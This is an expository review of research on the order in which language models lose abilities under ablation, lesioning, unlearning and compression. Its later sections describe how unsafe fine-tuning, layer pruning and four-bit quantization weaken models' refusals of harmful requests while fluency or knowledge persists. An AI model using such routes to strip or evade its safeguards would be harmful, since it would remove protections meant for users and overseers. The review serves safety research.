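The order of learning is clearer in staged training. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) reports training language models first on strings of brackets, then on English web text. Every opening bracket had a matching closing one, but pairs could cross, as in ([)]. Starting with brackets let a one-billion-parameter model reach the same error on English with 33% fewer training tokens in total than training on English alone.

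To find out why, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model on brackets for 500 steps and identified the half of its attention heads that best preserved its performance on them. They then trained the model on English for 10,000 steps. When they kept only the bracket heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model predicted English and recognized grammatical sentences better than when they kept a random half. It did worst, or nearly worst, when they kept only the non-bracket heads.

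Removing heads that took on a role in the first 500 steps harmed the later skill, even after 10,000 steps of other training. The other heads mattered too, since the bracket half alone performed worse than the full model. It fell much further behind on word forms than on syntax and meaning, which makes sense if brackets mainly teach a model to track structure.

This supports half of the dependence argument, that removing A's machinery harms B. The other half, that removing what training on English added would spare the bracket skill, might not hold, because 10,000 training steps without brackets could already have destroyed that skill.

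These heads may also not be specific to brackets. Some heads may be useful for almost any sequence, and pruning on brackets would tend to keep more of them than a random half would include. A stricter comparison would use heads chosen in the same way for an unrelated task.

### When a skill outgrows its first route

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) ablated attention heads at successive checkpoints of Pythia models to see whether the models' dependence on those heads changed during training. They studied how the models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as *lamb* in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". A model scored well if the distances between its representations of the word predicted people's judgments of how closely related the meanings were.

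In the model with 14 million parameters, the score rose sharply between about steps 1,000 and 2,000. Around the same time, two heads in the third layer began to attend from the noun to the word before it. Rivière and Trott disabled these heads by setting the weights that direct their attention to zero. As a control, they disabled two other heads in the same layer. Disabling the target heads reduced the score, measured as a percentage of its original value, by about 21 points more than disabling the control heads did.

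Disabling one of the two target heads did more harm early in training, and disabling the other did more harm later. Rivière and Trott tentatively call this "passing the baton".

In a model with 410 million parameters, disabling the most promising heads had a tiny effect. In its final layers, the resulting loss differed from that caused by disabling control heads only at step 1,000, about when the skill began to appear. We would expect this if the model had first relied on those heads and then developed other routes. Each head may also matter less because this larger model has 384 of them.

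If a network develops other routes to a skill, an ablation at the end of training can miss a dependence that existed earlier. Any tendency for dependence to make networks lose skills in the reverse of the order they learned them should then weaken as training continues, and larger models may show less of it.

### Simulated aphasia

Several groups have tried to reproduce aphasia by damaging language models. Their studies compare damage to different parts of a model rather than abilities learned at different times, but they show how much the choice of target matters and how hard a good control is to choose.

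Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to reproduce two types of aphasia: Broca's, in which people speak with effort and little grammar, and Wernicke's, in which they speak fluently but make little sense. They fine-tuned copies of two models on transcripts from each group of patients and ranked the models' units by how much they contributed to fitting the transcripts. They then replaced the weights of the highest-ranked units, up to 2% of the total, with random values.

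One model was an ordinary dense network, and the other was a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 64 small subnetworks and uses only eight for each token. The researchers scored both models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test, that can be given as text.

In both models, targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. When asked "How are you today?", the mixture-of-experts model replied in a full sentence after random lesions but said only "Yes" after lesions aimed at Broca's aphasia. Lesions aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered this model's score faster than those aimed at Broca's. In the dense model, the two kinds of targeted lesion ended up lowering the score by about the same amount.

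The random control shows that the chosen units mattered more than average, but not that they were specific to a type of aphasia. The ranking multiplies each weight by its gradient, so it probably favors large, heavily used weights, whose loss would harm almost any ability. Units ranked the same way on transcripts from healthy speakers would have made a better control. The clinical cutoff is also not very informative, because the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82 and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so losing about one point was enough for a diagnosis.

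In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared five models of about a billion parameters each with patients, symptom by symptom. Each lesion zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer. Another language model then checked the 112,426 resulting outputs for symptoms such as missing function words.

Roll and colleagues used random masks within the chosen matrix and did not compare these lesions with random damage across the whole network. They compared attention lesions with feed-forward lesions at the same layer and severity, and shuffled the labels to see how large a difference chance could produce. Symptoms appeared in 56.8% of outputs after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions. The mix of symptoms also differed by a small but reliable amount.

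Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and sound-like errors peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Beyond about 70%, lesions had almost no effect. These peaks do not show which symptom was more common at a given depth, so they do not establish that moving the lesion reverses the order of loss.

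The damaged models did not closely resemble patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of model outputs and 10.9% of human texts, while word-finding difficulty appeared in 0.3% of model outputs and 22.2% of human texts. In a smaller set that clinicians had scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model outputs did. Part of the difference comes from always choosing the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

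Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, reported a much closer match. They added noise to a random share of the units in one of the 40 layers of a model that can process images, then asked it to name pictures from a standard clinical test. They sorted its responses into seven categories, such as correct names, related words (*corn* for *peas*) and invented words, and compared the counts with those of 278 stroke patients.

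For 97.8% of patients, at least one lesion matched the patient's counts in six or all seven categories, within the variation expected between two tests of the same person. But Yang and colleagues had 200,000 lesions to choose from, with 50 random selections of units for each of 4,000 settings. When they took the median across the 50 selections, the share of patients matched fell to 55.8%. The higher figure mostly shows how many patterns of loss a researcher can produce by searching for the right lesion.

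In a fairer comparison, only five lesion settings were drawn at a time. These matched 34.9% of patients on at least six categories, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles that kept the typical count in each category but removed the links between categories. The lesions therefore reproduced some of the structure in patients' errors, though they did no better than the artificial profiles when only five categories had to match.

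This study used random damage as its main condition and targeted damage as the control. Confining the noise to the units most involved in naming changed the share of patients matched by only about one percentage point. The choice of layer mattered far more. Averaged over all doses, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly after damage to the first layer and 71.9% after damage to the last. Damage to early layers mostly caused it to give no answer, while heavy damage to late layers caused it to produce made-up words.

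Some errors that patients make were rare in the model wherever noise was added. Patients often say a real word that sounds like the right one. Among patients who mainly make this error, it accounts for about 38% of responses, but in the model it averaged no more than about 3.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does not organize real words by sound, so damage rarely makes it replace a word with a similar-sounding one.

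### Removing memorized text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) chose what to ablate by curvature, a property of the weights, instead of by task. Curvature is how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move from their trained values in a given direction. Reciting a memorized passage requires precise weights, so the curvature measured on that passage alone is high, but different passages rely on different directions.

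Suppose each of 1,000 memorized passages has a curvature of 100 in its own private direction, zero in the other passages' private directions, and 1 in a direction they all share. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is only 0.1 in each private direction but still 1 in the shared one. The directions used for recitation are therefore among the flattest when curvature is averaged over a large sample of text.

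To find these directions in a model with 7 billion parameters, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of text through it. For each feed-forward weight matrix, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients at the output, and found the main directions in which each varied. Pairing an output direction $i$ with an input direction $j$ gives one component of the matrix. Its estimated curvature is

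$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how much the gradients and activations vary in those directions. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The edited model recited much less memorized text, including passages that nobody had marked for removal. The method suppressed these unmarked passages better than BalancedSubnet, an existing technique that needs examples of what to forget, and did less harm to the model's prediction of ordinary text. Arithmetic and fact recall consistently got worse. Logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a passage in the prompt were preserved, and reasoning sometimes improved.

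Merullo and colleagues think that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized directions that few inputs use. The loss of these skills is weak evidence for this on its own, because random damage also destroys long sums and rare facts early. Performance also tended to fall more on tasks whose data activated the removed components more strongly, which is better evidence.

The method removes whatever contributes little on average, so an ability may be vulnerable only because the sample text rarely requires it. If the sample had contained many sums, the directions used for arithmetic would probably have shown higher curvature, and the same procedure might not have removed them. The order in which abilities were lost would then have changed, even though the model had learned the same things at the same times.

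The dependence argument helps explain why reasoning survived. A logic problem that states all its premises requires little stored knowledge, so a model can solve it after losing many facts. A problem that combines reasoning with exact calculation should fail if the model can no longer calculate accurately. If the model had learned its facts before it learned to reason, this edit would have removed the earlier ability and kept the later one. The dependence argument allows this as long as the later ability does not use the mechanisms behind the earlier one.

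## Unlearning and the time at which knowledge was learned

Developers who want a model to lose private details or a dangerous skill seldom know which weights to delete. They can instead use examples of the unwanted material to train the network further until it stops producing it. In a direct test, this usually worked worst on recently learned material, the opposite of what would be expected if networks lose first what they learned last.

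### Training in reverse

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training with the sign of the weight updates reversed. Developers take a question $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model should lose, work out which small weight changes would make the answer more probable, and make the opposite changes. They repeat this for every example in the unwanted material, usually called the forget set.

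Nothing in this procedure determines when to stop. The log-probability of an answer can keep falling forever, and a long run ruins the whole model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) therefore weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's current probability of giving the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before unlearning, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, each push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as strong as in gradient ascent. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, it has dropped to 0.18 by the time the answer is a hundredth as likely as before. A variant called SimNPO leaves out $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the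 push depends on how probable the answer is now, not on how far it has fallen.

Other methods teach the model a replacement, such as "I don't know" or a random answer. Many developers also train on a retain set, a sample of what the model should keep. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that set would guarantee this, but it costs too much for a large language model.

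### One forget set in four positions

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models (about 1 to 14 billion parameters) on four datasets in turn. The datasets contained 4,000 instruction-following examples, 4,000 questions about fictional authors, 8,000 school mathematics problems and 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests.

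The refusals were the forget set. The researchers placed them first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in the same order, so all four versions of a model were trained on the same data equally often. They then unlearned the refusals in a single pass, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, without a retain set. They measured forgetting as the drop in the average log-probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. The table gives the results for gradient ascent.

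| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.48 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.33 | 10.1 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.62 | 8.1 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.86 |

These are natural logarithms, so in Llama 8B the refusals became about 18 times less likely if the model had learned them last and almost three million times less likely if it had learned them first. The two largest models changed less, partly because the researchers used a lower learning rate for them.

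In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last, a pattern Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. Both exceptions were Qwen models unlearning with SimNPO. In Qwen 1.5B, the score was 0.7 for refusals learned first and 1.9 for those learned last. In Qwen 14B, it was 0.2 for first, 0.6 for second and 1.0 for last. The paper acknowledges only the exception in Qwen 1.5B.

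The negative score for Qwen 14B means that refusals became more probable on average. Gradient ascent directly lowered the probability of only the wording in the forget set, but the score also covers the rephrasings, so some probability may have moved from one way of refusing to another.

Most of these results come from single runs, because training was expensive. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 1.5B with four random seeds, and the differences between positions remained. In the same model, the recency effect also appeared at other learning rates and with a different schedule for lowering the rate. In a Llama model, it appeared only at the higher rates. The forget set always consisted of refusals, which are a habit of responding, so the results might be different for facts.

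The order of training also affected what else the models lost. In Llama 13B and Qwen 14B, the change in mathematics accuracy during unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

### Why the order matters at all

In the linear networks described earlier, the order of training leaves no mark on the outputs if the last phase includes every item. Staged fine-tuning breaks that condition. Yu and colleagues worked out the consequences for linear regression with more weights than it needs to fit the data. One model fits dataset A and then dataset B, and another fits B and then A. In each stage, the model minimizes

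$$\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the current inputs and correct outputs, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$. The two orders almost always produce different weights.

Gradient ascent then enlarges the difference. If the models' weights differ by $\Delta_0$ before unlearning, then after $t$ steps they differ by

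$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\right)^{t}\Delta_0,$$

where $X_U$ holds the inputs of the $k$ examples in the forget set, $\eta$ is the step size and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of weights unchanged. With one weight, one example whose input is 1, and a step size of 0.1, the difference grows by 20% at every step. A gap of 0.01 becomes 0.95 after 25 steps. With many weights, the gap grows only in the directions that the forget set uses, but this is enough to drive the two models' predictions apart exponentially. Eventually, at most one of them can be close to a model retrained without the forget set.

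The theorem is less dramatic than it sounds. In the one-weight example, the gap between the models grows by 20% a step, but so does the error on the forget set, which unlearning is meant to increase. The gap therefore stays a constant share of that error. The theorem also doesn't predict which order makes unlearning slower, and its forget set doesn't have to be part of A or B.

The same arithmetic may explain the recency effect, though. Suppose unlearning has to raise the error to 1. This takes 38 steps if the model has just learned the material and has an error of 0.001, but 13 if later training has already raised the error to 0.1.

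Language models have a similar property. When gradient ascent lowers the probability $p$ of a token, the gradient with respect to the model's score for that token is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is ten times as large at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.99. But Yu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely evens out differences in gradient size. If they also used it for unlearning, these differences can explain only part of the effect.

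### Had later training already weakened the older refusals?

If this explanation is right, the older refusals were easier to remove because later training stages had already weakened them. The recency effect would then result from catastrophic forgetting.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an answer's initial probability doesn't fully determine how fast it disappears during unlearning. In both Llama 1B and Llama 8B, two versions of the model that made almost identical predictions before unlearning diverged once it began. An answer can be equally probable in two models but easier to disrupt in one of them. Later training might leave the answer's probability intact while changing the weights that produce it, so that a small further change does more harm.

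The results for the other positions also fit poorly with gradual weakening. If every later stage weakened the refusals a little more, they should be easiest to remove when learned first, then second, then third, and hardest when learned last. None of the 15 combinations shows this order. Which dataset came after the refusals may matter more than how many did.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a model may be over-trained on its last dataset because the learning rate drops toward the end of training, which lets the weights settle. But they restarted the learning-rate schedule at every stage, so the rate also dropped at the end of training on each earlier dataset. The last dataset differs mainly in that no later training changed the weights.

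A better test would train on a mix of all four datasets before unlearning, continuing until the refusals were equally probable in every version. Rubruck and colleagues did something similar with their small networks, and most of the apparent effect of order disappeared. If the recency effect remained after this training, it would be hard to attribute to recent practice alone.

### Traces of training order inside the network

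Some trace of training order survives mixed training. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model in six stages, each with questions about different famous people. They replaced all 16,000 names with random strings so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers of the model's internal activity, to tell which stage a name came from.

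The probes distinguished names in the first stage from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train the probes. Accuracy was only 52% between the first and second stages, where guessing would give 50%, and 62% between the last two. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, the probes still distinguished the first and last stages with about 63% accuracy. When the researchers mixed the data from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

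This signal combines how recently the model was trained on a name with how much it was trained on it, so it does not record when the model first learned the name. When the researchers trained the model on an old dataset again in a seventh stage, the activity for that dataset moved to the most recent end of the scale. Training on a dataset for 15 passes instead of five also moved its activity in that direction. Recency and amount of practice are hard to separate in patients too. Differences in the model's confidence or in the overall strength of its activity did not fully explain the signal.

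Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test unlearning, so it is unclear whether the trace affects it. The trace does show how two models can give similar answers but differ internally because they learned things in a different order, as may be true of Yu and colleagues' Llama models.

### Frequent facts and memorized images

Frequency also affects unlearning. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Biographies of about a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others. All the biographies were in the training data from the start, so the two groups differed in frequency but not in when the models began training on them.

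The models learned to answer questions about the frequent people sooner, but by the end they answered about 80% correctly for every group. The researchers then used gradient ascent on questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people. But when the model had to complete a sentence from a biography, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent people than for the rare ones.

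The knowledge that the models could use earliest was therefore the hardest to remove, as the reverse-order claim predicts. However, frequency explains both why the models could use this knowledge early and why it was hard to remove, just as it could explain the pattern in patients' words. Krishnan and colleagues likewise found that in OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data, rare facts, such as little-mentioned capitals, disappeared faster and more completely than facts at least 100 times as common.

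Memorization is harder to interpret. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied image classifiers and measured how much a network had memorized image $i$ by

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid i \text{ left out}).$$

An ordinary picture of a cat scores near 0 because a network can learn to recognize it from other pictures of cats. If the picture is mislabeled, it scores near 1, because a network predicts the label it was given only after training on that picture.

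Zhao and colleagues found that sets of highly memorized images were harder to unlearn with most methods, meaning that the result was further from what retraining without those images would produce. Unlearning an ordinary photo of a cat requires almost no change, because a network retrained without it would still recognize the cat. Unlearning a mislabeled photo requires a large change, because the retrained network would not predict the wrong label.

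Measuring accuracy gives nearly the opposite impression. After unlearning, networks often still classified the least memorized images correctly, while their accuracy on the most memorized ones could fall sharply. Toneva and colleagues found that networks also tend to learn odd and mislabeled images late and forget them repeatedly. These late-learned images can therefore be the first to be lost when measured by accuracy, even though they can be the hardest to unlearn by the other standard. Unlearning methods that train the network on wrong labels did better on highly memorized images than on ordinary ones, because they made the network misclassify ordinary images that a retrained network would still get right.

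Unlearning was also harder when the network represented the forget set and the retain set in similar ways. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the pathways that language models use to produce each answer. Answers that were hard to unlearn relied on longer pathways, closer to the model's output. When they used pathways to select a difficult forget set, unlearning was 14.1 points less effective on average than with the standard set. Neither study varied when the network learned the material. A fair test of timing would have to match early and late material on both properties.

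### The order of forgetting within a task

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) compared the order in which a model learned individual questions with the order in which it forgot them. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of 21 tasks, in which every question had two possible answers. They then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers, which should reduce its accuracy to 50%.

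On new questions from the same task, accuracy fell to 50% for several tests of grammar and logical entailment but was still 86% for one set of science questions. How much accuracy fell depended mostly on the task tested, not on which task had supplied the random answers. This resembles Wang and Bagci's finding that language models lose abilities in much the same order under different kinds of damage. Accuracy also tended to fall less on tasks where the model had been more confident, although confidence did not predict which questions within a task the model would forget.

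Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by recording when the model's confidence in the correct answer to a question first fell to 60%. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers again and recorded when its confidence returned to 60%. Across tasks, the questions it relearned first were typically the last it had forgotten, but the correlation was modest.

This supports the reverse-order claim less than it may seem to, because the researchers measured the order in which the model relearned the questions, not the order in which it originally learned them. The procedure could also produce some of the link. A question forgotten near the end of the random training has had little time to fall far below 60%, so it may need only a little retraining to rise above 60% again, while one forgotten early could have fallen much further.

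### Removed or only suppressed

To see whether the random training had removed the answers or only suppressed them, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's internal activity from before and after that training. The probes could identify correct answers about as well afterward, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become random. The random training had changed how the model used the information more than it had removed the information.

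Krishnan and colleagues found the same gap without using probes. Their models could complete biographies with facts that they no longer gave when questioned, and the gap grew with model size. After refusal training, the smallest model answered questions with "I don't know", which alone would suggest that it had lost all the facts, but it could still complete at least 98% of the biographies accurately, whether the person appeared often or rarely in the training data.

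When Zhang and colleagues retrained their model on the correct answers, they used a hundredth of the original learning rate to stop it from learning every question in one pass. Such fast relearning may be a case of savings, but they did not compare its speed with that of learning an equally difficult new task.

A better test is to retrain the model on some of the lost facts and see whether the others return too. If they do, and they cannot be inferred from the retrained facts, the model must have kept something about them. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a classifier's accuracy on the least memorized images fell, then recovered while the classifier was unlearning other images, although the retain set no longer included the recovered ones. This is not evidence that the classifier had kept something about those images, since a network that had never trained on them would also recognize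 most of them.

Because of such recoveries, the result can depend on the order of removal as well as the order of learning. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that making the same edits in a different order gives a different result, especially when the edited concepts overlap.

"Lost first" can mean that an answer is the first to disappear or that the knowledge behind it is the first to become unrecoverable. Suppose unlearning stops a model from giving both an old fact and a recent one. Retraining restores the old fact after 200 steps and the recent one after 900, while learning an equally difficult new fact takes 1,000. The model stopped giving both answers at the same time, but it lost much more of its knowledge of the recent fact.

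Yu and colleagues' main experiment measured only how fast the refusals became less probable. Recently learned refusals could be slow to suppress and also slow to return afterward. The slow suppression would contradict the reverse-order claim about answers, but the slow return would support it for the knowledge behind them.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the order of learning can affect whether forgetting extends beyond a specific wording. Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer. They taught these responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent on one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became improbable. In the other two, the second compliant wording also became less probable than the refusal,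 so the model had become less likely to comply, not just to use a particular phrase.

Those two orders were the only ones in which the model had learned the targeted wording first. The position of the second wording does not explain the difference, because it came last in one order where both wordings fell and in one where only the target fell. If two of the six orders had been chosen at random, the chance of choosing these two would be 1 in 15. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one model and 40 requests, but it agrees with the recency effect in that the oldest material was the easiest to remove thoroughly.

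## Behaviours added in the last stages of training

Developers usually teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests near the end of training. If a network loses first what it learned last, damage should stop the model from refusing before it destroys much of what the model knows about chemistry. This is the most important practical prediction people draw from the reverse-order claim, because developers routinely compress and fine-tune models, and either could weaken a model's safeguards while sparing its knowledge.

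The prediction as stated requires that late training leave older capabilities in place, that late additions fail before those capabilities do, and that they fail first because they were added late. There is good evidence that older capabilities mostly stay in place, mixed evidence that late additions fail first, and very little evidence that timing is the reason.

### A thin change over older skills

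In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied small models whose skills they had chosen. They pretrained a model to count how often a given letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so a model that could already count *a* could get the answer by adding one to that count.

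When pretraining had included few examples of counting *b*, the models apparently took this shortcut. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons that most interfered with counting *a*. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 of these neurons restored the ability to count *a* and made the models worse at counting *b*. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. Fine-tuning can change more than this, since a higher learning rate sometimes made the older skill harder to detect in the model's internal activity.

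They then tried models trained on short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen a twist. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for that model and for two of the six fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
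|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with added randomization | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model in the second row seemed to have lost the skill as completely as if it had never learned it, but at first it relearned the skill faster. After 30 steps, all six fine-tuned versions were ahead of the model that had never seen twists. This comparison is a proper test of savings, but almost all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories.

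A thin change is not necessarily fragile. Jain and colleagues found the wrapper by looking for it, but random damage would often miss it. Suppose a wrapper needs 10 of a model's 1,000 neurons and damage silences 2% of all neurons at random. All 10 will still work 82% of the time (0.98^10). An older skill that uses 200 neurons will lose about four of them, though it may work without them. The experiments therefore show that older skills can survive fine-tuning, but not that random damage would remove the newer ones first.

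### Why a small dataset might give way

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect what a model learns late in training to be fragile. The argument is about compression in a different sense, that of encoding text in as few bits as possible. A model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits, so the paper treats training as a search for one code that suits several datasets.

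Call the pretraining data $D_1$, the much smaller set of examples of desired behavior $D_2$, and a still smaller set of later fine-tuning data $D_3$. The code depends on how common each pattern is in all the data together, so larger datasets influence it more. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the code suits the first two datasets, and $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$, then

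$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional up to a bounded factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the behavioral data, adding a little $D_3$ worsens the code for the behavioral data roughly 1,000 times as fast as for the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

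This result doesn't depend on the order of training. The code covers all three datasets together, so the model would lose just as much on a small dataset if it had seen that dataset first. The theorem supports the prediction that the effects of safety training are lost before those of pretraining, but it does so because the safety dataset is smaller. It also describes an ideal model that keeps fitting all the old data, which models don't do in ordinary fine-tuning.

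In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model after each third of its fine-tuning and trained each saved version on the answers of the others. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The difference ranged from about 0.1% to 30%. They took this as a sign that models resist leaving their pretrained state. But the earlier versions may also have written more predictable answers, which would lower the error of any model trained on them.

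In another experiment, two models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. The early decline was also faster in larger models, and in models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

The effect of longer pretraining fits the theorem, but the effect of more safe examples fits less well, because a larger behavioral dataset should be harder to displace. Ji and colleagues suggest that the models trained on more safe examples had moved further from their pretrained state and so returned to it faster. Their tests don't show which capabilities are lost first, since they scored only safety and, in a parallel task, how positive the models' film reviews were. The second round of fine-tuning directly contradicted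 the safety training but did not particularly conflict with chemistry, so it would probably have harmed safety first even if the model had learned safety at the start.

### Refusals in compressed models

Compression is a fairer test, because it doesn't train the model against any one behavior. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their safety score is the average of the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. A model that never refuses therefore scores 50%, which they treat as chance. The table gives the share of each score that remained after the layers were removed, corrected for chance.

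| Model | Calling software functions | Mathematics | Knowledge | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 7% | None | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 24% | 37% | 20% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 6% | 68% | 29% | 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4% | 2% | 9% | 64% | 66% |

On average, safety and instruction following held up best of the six abilities tested, which also included producing structured data. This is the opposite of what was predicted. But the knowledge results for Llama and OLMo are weak evidence, because the intact models scored only 7 and 11 percentage points above chance. Of the other two models, SmolLM2 kept far more of its knowledge than of its safety score, as predicted, but Qwen kept more of its safety score.

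Function calling failed almost completely in every model. Models usually learn this skill late, but its loss doesn't clearly support the prediction, because function calling also requires an exact format, and Wang and Bagci found that strict formats fail early. Mathematics, which models begin to learn in pretraining, failed almost as completely.

Refusals fell sharply after pruning, but the corrected safety score does not show this. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29–51% afterward. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a model too damaged to write a sentence would count as complying. They did not check whether the answers that replaced refusals were harmful.

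Qwen seems to have lost the tendency to refuse more than the ability to recognize danger, since it refused both unsafe and harmless requests less often after pruning. The intact model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. The pruned model's safety score was about 58%, which means that it refused between 12% and 34% of the harmless requests.

Refusals also came back easily. When the researchers retrained the pruned models on a million-token mixture that included refusals, safety scores returned to 96–104% of their original values, while mathematics scores returned to only 15–38%. The researchers did not compare these models with one that had never learned to refuse, so we can't tell whether the pruned models had kept part of the skill or whether refusing is easy to learn.

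Quantization can weaken refusals without making a model's writing noticeably worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while text quality stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that store each weight in four bits. The other two used formats with about two or three bits per weight.

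Formats that use five or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model, according to the language model that judged the answers. The same was true of another format that uses about four bits, so the number of bits alone cannot explain the losses.

Kadadekar's measure of quality reflects how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer and how coherent the text is. It does not measure knowledge, since a model can write fluently after forgetting many facts. The results show that refusals can fail before fluency does, but not whether they fail before knowledge is lost.

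The quantized models may still contain the mechanism for refusal. Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Kadadekar found that this direction was almost unchanged in every quantized model tested, even those that had mostly stopped refusing. Perhaps activity in those models no longer moved far enough in that direction to trigger a refusal.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares refusals with knowledge more directly, in five models. Qwen2.5-7B lost the least accuracy on medical questions, yet its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% with four-bit weights. This fits the prediction, but only one other model lost a substantial share of its refusals. The models differed from each other by much more than this before quantization, with refusal rates from 10.2% to 74.9%. *Silent Alarm* (2026)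 also cites earlier findings that quantization can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

### What else sets late training apart

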